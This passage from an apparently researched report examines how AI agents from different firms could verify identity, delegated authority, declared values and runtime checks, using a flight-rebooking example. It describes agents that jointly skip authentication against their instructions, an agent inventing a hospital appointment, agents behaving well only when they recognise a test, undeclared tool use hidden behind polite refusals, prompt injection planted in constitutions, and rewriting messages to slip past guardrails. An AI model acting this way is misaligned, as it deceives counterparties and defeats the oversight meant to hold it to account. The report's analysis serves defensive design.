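In a more serious failure, one agent did not authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough and went on to issue a credential, against their instructions. This happened only once in more than 800 runs, so the rate can't be estimated, and the models were from the GPT-4 generation. But signatures don't help if the agents can agree not to ask for them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code handle the exchange, while the model decides when to start a dialogue and what to share.

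Xu and colleagues handled authentication in code and measured the speed and cost of their system, AgentDID. Registering an identifier on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 on the real one. That is cheap for a long-lived agent, but a travel company that created a new identifier for each of a million trips would pay $880,000. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. In the Berlin prototype, the language models were so slow that ledger lookups and code together took less than 1% of the time.

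AgentDID also tests the other agent's current state. It sets a small task, such as summarising a text and computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of it, to check that the agent and its tools are working. It can then compare hashes of both agents' records of the conversation to detect whether either has lost part of the conversation. The procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty ran it at once, but fifty pairs is a small test for a system meant to serve millions of agents.

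Xu and colleagues offer a proof that forgery is infeasible if issuers do their job correctly, but they did not test attacks. The proof also defines readiness by what the other agent can observe, so an agent that secretly forwarded the task to a better one would count as ready, though it might not do the actual work as well.

### Delegation over several hops

Suppose the travel company's agent asks another firm's accessibility agent which aircraft can carry the wheelchair, and that agent uses a search agent to look up flight times. Each agent should receive only the authority its part of the task requires.

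| Agent | May do | May spend | May disclose | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company's agent | Change the booking | €80 | Chair size, battery type, ability to manage steps | 12:00 |
| Accessibility agent | Ask airlines about aircraft | Nothing | Chair size, battery type | 11:00 |
| Search agent | Look up flight times | Nothing | Nothing | 10:30 |

If Aᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may take and tᵢ is the time its authority ends, each delegation from agent i to agent i+1 must satisfy Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ ≤ tᵢ. An airline that receives a question from the accessibility agent has to verify every link back to the passenger, because otherwise an agent in the middle could claim authority that nobody gave it.

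South describes two ways an agent can narrow the authority it passes on. With OAuth Token Exchange, the travel company's agent asks an authorisation server for a weaker token to pass on. The server can enforce the limits and stop issuing tokens when the passenger changes her mind, but each delegation has to wait for the server. Tokens called macaroons and biscuits instead let an agent add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

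A macaroon does this with a chain of codes. The issuer uses a secret key K and a one-way function H to compute c₀ = H(K, token). To forbid payments, the agent computes c₁ = H(c₀, "no payments") and passes on c₁ but not c₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the first because it can't compute c₀ from c₁. Anyone who checks the final code needs K, so macaroons work best when the service that issued them also checks them. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so an airline could check one that the travel company had issued.

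Neither method by itself limits how much several helpers can spend in total. Suppose the travel company's agent, with its €80 limit, gives two helpers limits of €80 each. Both delegations satisfy the subset rule, but together the helpers can spend €160. Someone has to divide the budget in advance or keep a running total, and a running total requires the kind of central service that macaroons and biscuits don't need.

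The subset rule also requires the organisations to agree on what each permission includes. For example, they must agree on whether "change the booking" allows an agent to give up the aisle seat the passenger reserved. South suggests that an AI model could translate a person's plain-language instruction into precise permissions for software to enforce. But the passenger would approve only her own instruction, so she might not notice a mistake in the translation.

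*AI Identity* (2026), a review of current standards, finds that authentication is the most mature function, while delegation is partly solved for simple cases and "completely unaddressed for multi-hop chains". *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding signed limits to an agent's credentials at each stage from its developer to the running program, so that a later mistake in a policy setting can't widen them. It is a position paper with no performance tests, and signed limits don't show an agent whether a permitted action is what the person it acts for wanted.

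### Revoking authority

Suppose the passenger cancels the request. The travel company can stop its own agent at once, but the accessibility and search agents may hold tokens that stay valid for another hour or half-hour. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents like this one, because there is no clear way to reach every agent that has received a token.

Organisations can report security events to each other in close to real time through the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol, but only if they are connected to it. Issuers can also keep credentials short-lived. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, propose an index of agents with credentials that last less than five minutes, and say that this allows revocation in under a second. Expiry alone can't achieve that, because a five-minute credential revoked at a random moment would remain usable for another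 two and a half minutes on average. To reject it sooner, the service checking the credential has to consult a live status list, which the design also includes.

If the airline can't reach the list, it must either refuse valid requests or risk accepting revoked credentials. It could reasonably answer a question about flight times but refuse to change a booking. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent may use a credential. A single use would be enough to change the passenger's flight, so if the airline counts uses, it could reject a thief who tried the credential afterwards.

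Revoking a credential may not remove the agent's registrations with other services, so South recommends deleting the agent's identity from every connected system after a compromise.

### Payment mandates

Delegated authority is most developed commercially in payments, probably because software can compare amounts, recipients and dates exactly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South described it in October 2025, records the user's instructions in signed mandates. The passenger might first sign an Intent Mandate telling her agent to rebook her on a flight tomorrow for up to €80. When the agent finds a seat for €62, she signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. If she authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, but only when the purchase meets her conditions precisely.

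Proof, an identity company, released a related protocol called x401 in October 2026. According to the press release *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* (PYMNTS), the agent carries the request, but the user's wallet signs it on her own device. If the agent changes the amount or recipient afterwards, the signature is no longer valid. A hijacked agent could still ask her to approve a bad purchase, so the protection depends on her reading the terms before she approves them.

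A mandate can also reveal too much, since an airline that knows the passenger would pay €80 has little reason to offer €62. Indicio's design would let her agent prove that it may spend the required amount without revealing her limit. But according to Biometric Update, Indicio has demonstrated only that an agent can verify a person's credential. Authentication and delegation between agents are still planned. The competing protocols also do not yet work together well. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on an effort to connect them.

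The travel company has to enforce the limit on disclosing medical information at its own action boundary, even if the airline has a signed copy of the limits. The airline can enforce a spending limit because it can reject a payment before it goes through, but it would find out that a message disclosed too much medical information only by reading it.

### What identity cannot show

Suppose the passenger's agent passes every step of the handshake and then invents a hospital appointment to get an earlier seat. Its key, credentials and delegation are all valid, and changing the flight is within its authority. The airline has no reason to refuse the request, and the handshake may even make the lie more believable.

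More detailed credentials would help only if they covered conduct. One of Xu and colleagues' examples records a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use. A dishonest agent could get that score. They also allow credentials for regulatory compliance, but such a credential describes the agent when it was assessed, and the travel company could change the agent's instructions the next day while keeping the same key. Zou and colleagues' identity card would also tie the agent to its developer, code package, operator and deployment context. This would make some substitutions easier to detect, but the approved code could still produce a misleading sentence.

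Knowing who an agent is becomes more useful once someone has discovered the misconduct. If the agents sign their messages as well as the handshake, the airline can prove which agent claimed the appointment and which company operates that agent. The passenger can prove that the airline's agent told her the 9.40 flight was full.

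## Declaring values to another agent and testing the declaration

Signed messages help the passenger only after something has gone wrong. To choose between airlines beforehand, her agent would need to know which rules each airline's agent claims to follow, in a form it can read and compare. It would also need some reason to believe that each airline's agent follows those rules.

### What an agent card leaves out

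Under A2A, the nearest thing to such a statement is the agent card. If the airline followed the sample card in Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), its own might contain:

```
name         Airline assistance agent
skill        rebook_assistance
description  Move passengers who need assistance to another flight
tags         rebooking, wheelchair, assistance
example      "Is there room for a powered wheelchair tomorrow?"
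```

This card doesn't cover what the agent does with medical details, what it counts as misleading, or whether it quotes everyone the same fares. The airline could add "we treat all passengers fairly" to the description, but the passenger's agent couldn't tell what the airline means by "fairly".

Operators use cards to find agents and route tasks to them, but nothing in a card makes an agent stay within its declared skills. Red Hat notes that if an agent goes beyond those skills, it is unclear whether the developer, the platform or the company using the agent is accountable.

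### The six layers of the Value Context Protocol

The Value Context Protocol (VCP), from the AI safety project Creed Space, is meant to make an agent's values as readable as its skills. Its lead author, Nell Watson, argues in Creed Space's *The VCP Credo* that an agent should be able to read another agent's constitution before dealing with that agent, much as a person might read a company's privacy policy. She expects the agent to judge compatibility "in milliseconds", and says agents may refuse to serve one that won't disclose its constitution.

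Creed Space's *Core concepts* divides the protocol into six layers. The table's last column refers to version 4.2.0 of the project's software development kit (SDK).

| Layer | What it covers | Use in the rebooking | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names and versions of constitutions | The airline's constitution has a fixed name and version | No public registry yet |
| Transport | Signed packages | The reader can tell whether anyone has altered the constitution | In the SDK |
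| Semantics | Notation for styles, strictness and scope | Both agents describe their rules in one format | Mostly in the SDK |
| Adaptation | The user's situation and current state | A stricter rule applies when she travels with a child | Partly in the SDK |
| Messaging | Exchanges between agents, including safety warnings | The agents share context about the booking | Draft |
| Economic Governance | Whether a payment fits the user's mandate | A check stops a fare difference above €80 | Draft, not in the SDK |

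The two layers that matter most when strangers deal with each other, Messaging and Economic Governance, are therefore the least finished.

### A token for the passenger

Creed Space's *CSM-1 specification* defines a short text, called a token, that an agent can send to another service. The passenger's token might be:

```
VCP:1.0:passenger_17
C:user.passenger.private.traveller@1.0.0
P:A:3
G:rebook_flight:intermediate:reading
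X:🚶lim
F:mobility_limited
S:🔒present
```

The first line gives the format and her profile. The second names the constitution her agent follows, without including its text. `P:A:3` selects the "Ambassador" style, meant for business and negotiation, at level 3 on a scale from 0 (advisory only) to 5 (no exceptions). The fourth line gives her goal, her experience and how she prefers to learn. These details are more relevant to the guitar lessons in Creed Space's demonstrations than to a flight. The X and F lines both record that her mobility is limited. The last line records that she has private information, but not what it is.

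The mobility flag illustrates the protocol's main idea about privacy, which is to send the requirement and withhold the reason. The flag doesn't give the airline the three facts it needs for the rebooking, yet it reveals more than a search of flight times requires. According to Creed Space's *Security model*, such flags go to every platform, although a sample policy in *Core concepts* requires consent before a platform sees the flag for health considerations. The travel company would have to decide for itself which rule to follow.

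An optional eighth line describes the user's mood, energy and sense of urgency. This could help a tutor adjust a lesson, but an airline that learned the user was under severe time pressure could demand a higher fare. The specification requires applications to remove the line before sending the token unless the user consents.

Tokens have no signature or encryption of their own, so anyone who handles one in transit can read or change it. The agents would have to send tokens over a protected channel.

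### How a constitution reaches a model

The constitution is a separate, longer document. Creed Space's *Module 2*, a lesson in its online course, describes how an organisation packages it in a signed bundle. For the airline, the steps would be these:

1. The airline writes the constitution and computes a hash of it. It puts the hash in a manifest with its own name, the version, the period of validity and the length of the text.
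2. An auditor reviews the constitution and signs a statement about the review. The airline adds this statement to the manifest and signs the whole.
3. The airline publishes the bundle, and the program that runs its agent fetches it.
4. The program makes thirteen checks and stops at the first failure. It confirms, among other things, that the text matches the hash, that it trusts the issuer and the auditor, that both signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked the bundle and that the text contains no known prompt-injection patterns.
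5. If every check succeeds, the program places the constitution in the model's context, where the model reads it along with its other instructions.

After the fifth step, the constitution is an instruction that the model may or may not follow. VCP also provides for hooks, which are code that runs outside the model and can block or redact an output. Hooks resemble the rule monitors described earlier and are a stronger control than the instruction. The draft specification sorts them into hard rules, rules that depend on the situation, and advice about tone, but no SDK implements that scheme yet.

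The auditor's statement provides less assurance than it seems to. Creed Space's *Module 6* lists four types of statement, and only two let a bundle pass. In one, the auditor asserts that someone reviewed the text for prompt injection. In the other, the auditor asserts that the organisation holds whatever evidence its own definition of a full audit requires. A bundle with only a content-safety review fails. *Module 6* states that verification doesn't prove that a model followed the constitution or that the auditor showed good judgement.

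These steps were also designed for a program that loads its own agent's constitution. If the passenger's agent reads the airline's constitution, it could take in hidden instructions written by the other side in the negotiation. Creed Space concedes that signed content can still be malicious. It would be safer for a separate model with no access to the passenger's medical file to read the constitution and report only its rules.

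The passenger's side also cannot tell whether the bundle it received is the one the airline's agent uses. An airline that had loosened its rules could keep showing the older, stricter constitution until it expired.

### What the agents tell each other

Before two agents exchange bundles, one can send a VCP-Hello message listing the protocol features it supports, and the other replies with VCP-Ack. This establishes that they can read each other's formats but doesn't cover their values.

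An agent can send a one-line code for quick comparison. For example, `A3+P` means the Ambassador style at level 3 with a privacy scope. *Module 2* likens the code to a film's age rating and warns that many constitutions can share the same code. Under the Economic Governance draft, an agent could also state what it requires of the other party, such as a trust score of at least 0.6, a compliance certificate and no involvement in weapons, but none of these fields covers honesty.

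In Creed Space's demonstration *Relay*, one agent screens suppliers and hands its work to another that approves purchases. According to the project's *Pick a story*, the receiving agent checks whether the sender's constitution is compatible with its own. But the handoff is scripted, and the project wrote the assessment and the audit logs for it, so *Relay* illustrates such a check without testing one.

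### The protocol's standing

Creed Space openly acknowledges that VCP is unfinished. Its *Use and legal notices* (2026) states that version 3.1 is the current reference text but not a ratified release, that governance is interim, and that no independent body controls the protocol. The project published the SDK in September 2026 without independent review and has no certification programme.

A status record that Creed Space (2026) issued in August lists 337 conformance cases and two full implementations, in Python and Rust. The project controls both, and the record lists no independent ones. Even these two don't fully match the specification. The Rust version writes some details of the user's state in brackets instead of the colon form the specification requires, and it rejects the colon form. It also can't read the draft line on requirements for the other party. Tests between independent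 developers usually find such faults, which are easy to fix, but VCP hasn't had any such tests.

Creed Space's *What is VCP?* acknowledges that the protocol "cannot make a service obey it". This is the most important limit, and finishing the standard wouldn't remove it.

### Two meanings of "do not mislead"

Suppose both agents in the rebooking have valid, signed constitutions with a rule of the same name. In simplified form, the passenger's agent declares:

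```
id          do_not_mislead
rule        Say nothing that would give the other side a
            materially false belief, even if the words are true
exceptions  none
```

The airline's agent declares:

```
id          do_not_mislead
rule        Say nothing that contradicts the booking system
exceptions  none
```

Both companies could defend their version. The passenger's is closer to what people ordinarily mean by misleading. The airline's is a strict rule that code can enforce. They give different verdicts on quite ordinary statements by the airline's agent:

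| Statement | Passenger's rule | Airline's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The 9.40 is full", when it has room | Forbids | Forbids |
| "There are no seats on the nine o'clock flight", leaving out the 9.40 | Forbids | Allows |
| "Fares may go up soon", when the airline plans no increase | Forbids | Allows |
| "The flight takes an hour", when the system lists 58 minutes | Allows | Forbids |

Neither rule is stricter than the other in every respect. Both agents might still send the code `A3`, and comparing codes or rule names would show a perfect match.

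### Whether compatibility can be computed

Software can compare rules exactly when both sides use the same finite list of terms. Let R be the set of facts the airline requires and D the set the passenger's agent may disclose. The disclosure rules are compatible if R ⊆ D, which software can check in milliseconds. If the airline also requires a doctor's letter that the agent may not disclose, the test fails and identifies the letter as the problem.

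To compare the two rules on honesty, let S be the set of statements that the airline's rule allows and A the set that the passenger would accept. She is protected only if every statement in S is also in A (S ⊆ A). If S and A merely overlap, an honest conversation is possible but not guaranteed. Neither condition can be computed from the two rules as they stand, because nobody can list every sentence an agent might write.

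A tool in *vcp-sdk*, an older Creed Space package, assigns principles to categories in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges basic human values in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. The tool then flags tensions between principles. It might detect a clash between obedience and independence, but it would probably put two versions of "do not mislead" in the same category.

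The agents could instead apply their rules to a shared set of cases and count how often they agree. They agree on one of the four statements above, or 25%. If someone added 96 plain lies like the first, which both rules forbid, agreement would rise to 97%, but the same three disputes would remain. A compatibility score therefore depends heavily on who chose the cases. The list of disagreements is more useful than the score, because the passenger's agent can learn from it to ask about later flights.

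### When declared rules conflict

Refusing to deal with the other agent is the simplest response to a conflict, and Watson's credo tends to favour it. This works when the passenger can choose among several airlines, but if only one flies the route, her agent's refusal means she can't fly.

The agents could also combine their prohibitions, so that the airline's agent says only what both agents' rules allow. That would exclude all four statements in the table, but the agent could still say, "The nine o'clock is full, the 9.40 has room, and it takes 58 minutes." AgentBound's rule of taking the strictest verdict works the same way. This approach fails when one agent's rules require something the other's forbid. If the airline must see a doctor's letter before it carries a passenger who can't manage steps, and her agent may not send medical documents, she can't fly unless one of the rules is broken.

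A person then has to decide. She might agree to send the letter, or a clerk might accept something less revealing. VCP lets a check return the verdict "escalate" in such cases, but Creed Space's *Module 9* says that the current SDK turns every escalation into a block unless the application itself passes the case to a human reviewer.

Sometimes the agents can avoid the dispute by asking more precise questions. The passenger's agent could ask, "Is there any flight before noon with a free seat that can carry this wheelchair?" A false "no" would contradict the booking system and break both agents' rules, so their disagreement about omissions would no longer matter. This seems a better first step than negotiating what honesty means. If the agents agree on a definition, they could sign it. Jovancevic proposes a protocol for such agreements in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force,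 which writes internet standards. The protocol verifies that an agreement exists and that nobody has altered it, but the parties decide its content.

Ranjan, Gupta and Singh proposed the LOKA Protocol in 2025. Under VCP each agent declares its own rules, whereas LOKA would have agents reach ethical decisions together through a "Decentralized Ethical Consensus Protocol" that starts from shared ethical baselines. It would also use decentralised identifiers, verifiable credentials and messages that express an agent's intent. LOKA is a blueprint, and its designers did not test whether agents using the procedure would reach decisions, or whether those decisions would be better.

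The rebooking suggests some problems with voting. Two agents that disagree produce a tie. If other agents join the vote, someone has to decide which ones. Anyone can create decentralised identifiers, so the airline could bring as many voters as it liked unless each needed a credential from a trusted issuer. Above all, a majority can agree to something that wrongs the person affected. If the agents of five airlines vote that leaving out the 9.40 is acceptable, the passenger still misses a flight she could have taken. Creed Space's *Context that travels with you* also lists voting by the Schulze method, which compares ranked options in pairs. This method is sensible for choosing a meeting time, but it has the same weakness here.

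### Testing an agent against its card

Even a declaration that both sides understand may be false. Red Hat's AgentTrust, an open-source tool that the company announced in August 2026, tests whether an agent keeps to the skills on its card. It works as follows:

1. A program reads the card and generates test messages, called probes. Some fall within the declared skills and some clearly outside. Others are near misses, which use the right vocabulary for the wrong task.
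2. The program sends each probe to the agent, and a judge model scores the reply from 0 to 1 for compliance.
3. If the operator gives access to the traces, the program also looks up which tools the agent used. The tools that it used for legitimate probes become the baseline.
4. A judge model checks whether each tool in the baseline fits a declared skill.
5. The program adjusts the scores. Using a declared tool on a request outside the agent's scope halves the score, so 0.9 becomes 0.45. The score falls to zero if the agent uses an undeclared tool, or if it answers from memory when it should have looked something up. One use of an undeclared tool also reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero.

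For the airline's assistance agent, a near miss might be a question about compensation for a damaged wheelchair. The question mentions wheelchairs, but the card lists only rebooking.

Red Hat describes three kinds of violation, using a weather agent as its example. In the first, the agent used its weather tool to answer a question about hiking trails near Denver. In the second, it answered a question about Tokyo's weather with general remarks about the climate, without looking anything up. In the third, it politely refused a request outside its scope, but the trace showed that it had already used tools not listed on its card. Violations clustered at the near misses. Red Hat doesn't report how many agents or probes it tried or how often each violation occurred, so these findings illustrate what the method can detect but can't be used to estimate how common such conduct is.

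The polite refusal matters most when the two agents belong to different organisations, because it would have scored well on the reply alone. The airline can inspect its own agent's traces, but the passenger's side sees only the replies and would miss a case like this.

AgentTrust also tests scope, not values. An airline agent that uses only its declared booking tool would pass even if it never mentioned the 9.40 flight. A tester could extend the method by generating probes from a declared constitution. For example, it could ask for a seat at nine on a morning when the nine o'clock flight is full and the 9.40 has room, and record whether the agent mentions the later flight. To test equal treatment, it could send pairs of requests that differ only in whether the passenger uses a wheelchair, and compare the offers.

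The tool has other limits, most of which Red Hat acknowledges. Each test is a single exchange, but an agent may give way only after a long negotiation. The judge may share the agent's blind spots, or an agent may write replies that exploit the judge's biases. An agent with dozens of tools may use some so rarely that the legitimate probes never reveal them. The audit also takes place only after the agent has acted, though Red Hat hopes to move to checks that intervene while an agent works.

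### Agents that behave better when tested

An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory conditions and ran the full emissions controls only then. An airline could also route known auditors to a more scrupulous agent.

A model may also recognise a test without its operator's help. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would in effect have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. This doesn't show that models exploit the ability, but an isolated request to a weather agent to schedule a meeting can't be hard to recognise as a test. The identity checks described earlier make recognition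 easier, because a tester that signs in under its own name reveals that it is testing.

Testers can respond by disguising tests as ordinary business, as mystery shoppers do. They can rewrite real requests, spread them over weeks and send them through ordinary customer accounts. The number of tests they need depends on how often the agent recognises one. If an agent misleads 5% of customers and never recognises a test, 59 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. If it recognises half the tests and behaves well in those, it misleads in only 2.5% of tests, and the testers need 119. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, more tests won't help catch it.

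Tests are still worth running on agents that might cheat, because we can learn from a failure even if a pass is uninformative. They also catch agents that are merely careless and have no reason to hide it, such as one that goes beyond its scope whenever a question contains a familiar word.

The better response to deliberate cheating is to examine real conduct as well as test results. An auditor could compare how often the airline's agent mentioned a later flight in tests with how often it did so with ordinary passengers. A large gap would be evidence of both gaming the tests and misleading customers. But the airline holds the traces of the passenger conversations, so the auditor would need assurance, perhaps from secure hardware, that the traces are complete and unaltered.

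## Proving to an outsider that a check was run

Suppose the travel company checks its agent's messages for invented appointments. Before the agent may tell the airline that the passenger has to be at a hospital, the check looks for the appointment in her calendar. The airline wants to know that this check ran on the message it received, but it has no right to see her calendar, and the travel company doesn't want to reveal its agent's instructions. The company's word is not enough, so the airline needs evidence that nobody can produce without running the check.

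### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. According to *AI Identity*, it protects the program inside even from the operating system and the machine's owner, and keeps the program's data encrypted in memory. It can also show a distant party which program it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. In the rebooking, the steps would be these:

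1. The travel company publishes the code of its checking program. The airline builds the program from this code and computes its hash, which becomes the expected value.
2. The company starts the program in a TEE. The TEE computes the hash of whatever it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program checks a message and asks the TEE for an attestation document. The document contains the measurement and a second hash, which the program computes from the message.
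4. The TEE signs the document with a private key that the company can't read. A chain of certificates links this key to the chip maker or cloud provider.
5. The airline tests the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and recomputes the hash of the message it received.

The measurement would not match if the company had deleted a line from the check. The company also could not have written the document itself, because it does not have the key needed to sign it.

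The airline could leave the last step to a specialist service. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that the Internet Engineering Task Force's model of attestation separates the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the relying party. The airline would then have to trust the service too.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Sahara AI, apply this procedure to guardrails, a common name for runtime checks. They divide the software into a public wrapper program, f, and a private part, the agent with its prompt. The wrapper contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when the wrapper starts. The wrapper then loads the agent and its prompt as a secret, so they don't affect the measurement.

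When the agent receives an input x, it writes a reply r under the guardrail's control. The program then requests an attestation document that contains Hash(x, r). In the rebooking, x would be the airline's last message and r the reply from the passenger's agent. The airline has both, so it can recompute the hash without seeing the prompt or the calendar. If the airline includes a nonce in each message, as in the identity handshake, the company can't reuse an old document.

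Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. A small server inside the TEE is the agent's only route to a language model, and it applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches.

They also simulated three kinds of fraud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. This mainly confirms that the hashes and signatures work. The measurements of delay are more informative:

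| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Reply in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Producing the document | – | 0.098 s | – |
| Verifying the document | – | 0.005 s | – |

Ten attested messages would thus add about a second for the documents, and the agent's existing work would take about a third longer. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw, mostly because the TEE has to hold a whole operating system in memory. A year of continuous use would still cost only about $1,700, which is little for a travel company.

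In one version, the agent itself offers attestations during a chat, and each one covers only the reply. This is too weak for a negotiation, because an airline's agent that had truthfully written "There are no free seats" about one flight could present the same attested sentence as its answer about another.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A guardrail can run and still make mistakes, and in their test Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can rewrite a misleading message until it passes. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they suggest that the private agent contain only prompts and no executable code.

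Despite these risks, publishing the guardrail's code seems right when the parties are strangers. If the airline couldn't read the code, a valid measurement would show only that the company had run some program.

### Trusting the chip maker

The airline no longer has to take the travel company's word, but it has to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon to measure programs correctly and protect the signing keys. They argue that this adds no new party to trust, because the developer already uses Amazon's cloud. That is true for the developer, but the airline may have no dealings with Amazon.

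Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation moves trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing and similar traces. Sharma's *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes one failure of such hardware, StackWarp, a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that lets an attacker interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine. The fix requires new firmware. In the rebooking example, the attacker could be the travel company itself if it runs its own servers, so the airline would also have to check that the company's firmware is up to date.

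### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing some of its inputs. It relies on mathematics, so the airline would not have to trust a chip maker. In principle, it could show that a particular judge model, given the draft message and the calendar, output "complies".

To prove what a language model did, the prover first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A commitment works like a hash, in that the prover can't change the weights afterwards without detection. The prover then expresses every step of the computation as an equation that should equal zero: e₁ = 0, e₂ = 0, and so on up to eₙ = 0. Testing them all would take the airline as long as running the model. In simplified form, the proof instead tests one random combination:

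e₁ + e₂ρ + e₃ρ² + … + eₙρⁿ⁻¹ = 0

The random number ρ comes from a finite set of size |F|, and the prover can't choose it. If any equation is false, the left side is a polynomial in ρ with at most n − 1 roots, so it equals zero with probability at most (n − 1)/|F|, which is negligible when the set is large enough.

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main computing requirements, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports those of a competing system from MoonMath.ai.

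| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Time for one proof | 58.8 s (next token after a 1,024-token prompt) | 92.5 s (4,096 tokens) |
| Computing time compared with ordinary use | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17–21 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

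The 58.8 seconds comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares part of its name with the model and describes a verification method that needs less computation. The comparisons with ordinary use have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

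Solberg notes that FlashProve's proofs normally cover only the next token. That would be enough for a judge model that answers "yes" or "no". The agents would wait about 80 seconds per message for the proof and its verification, which is tolerable for one rebooking but not for a long negotiation.

However, FlashProve would reveal the passenger's calendar to whoever checks the proof, because the judge's prompt would contain it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve hides the model's weights, but the checker needs the prompt.

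Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An operator that had measured a judge's error rate would therefore have to measure it again for the whole-number version.

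Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the original model's computation while hiding its system prompt and the results of its tool calls. FlashProve-Next saves time by checking random samples of the computation. If a share σ of the work is bad, the probability that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, the system is designed to catch responses in which at least half the computation or half the tokens are bad. This is enough to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. But changing "has room" to "is full" affects only a few tokens, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The largest complete model for which Song reports a proving time had 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds.

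None of this is ready for use between agents. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code may not match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or other laboratories. Proofs about ordinary code should take much less computing power, since a rule monitor does far less computation than a language model. If the hospital had signed the calendar entry, a short program could prove that the passenger has an appointment that day without revealing the department.

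### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a much less resource-intensive approach, in which each organisation reports what its agents are running. The travel company would record the approved model and tools, and a hash of the system prompt, in its agent's identity credential. With each request, the computer that runs the agent would send a signed report of the current model, tools and prompt. The airline would compare this report with the credential and refuse the request if they differed. This would detect an instruction that an intruder had added to the agent's prompt, which identity checks alone would miss.

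Nguyen and Husain have released software that does this, but their results come from a separate simulation of eight organisations with university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 kinds of attack, most of them 75 times, and added ATI's protections one by one. With all the protections in place, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 91% without ATI and 92% with it. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

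The configuration check stopped every attempt to replace the model, a tool or the system prompt. This is unsurprising, since comparing two hashes should always reveal a difference. Without the check, 27% of attempts to alter the prompt still failed, because the models sometimes refused the planted instruction. The simulation provides little evidence about dealings between organisations, because it ran entirely in one program, with no signed reports. It also checked the agent about to answer a request, whereas the released software checks the agent that sends one.

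ATI has a more basic weakness when the travel company is dishonest. The report comes from the company's own computer, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that they can't detect a false report from a compromised machine. A TEE could address this, but they have not added one. The company also decides which prompt to approve, so it could approve one that tells the agent to invent appointments, and the airline would see only a matching hash. ATI therefore protects honest organisations against tampering, while Proof-of-Guardrail also gives some protection against a dishonest developer.

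### Tamper-evident logs

ATI also keeps a log of the agents' database reads and writes. Each entry names the agent, the model, the time and the tool, and includes a hash of the tool's inputs. To make tampering visible, each entry also includes the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = Hash(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 6. The organisation also signs every entry. In a short test, verification caught each altered field and each forged signature. It did not catch entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone with the signing key, including the travel company, can also rewrite the log from the beginning.

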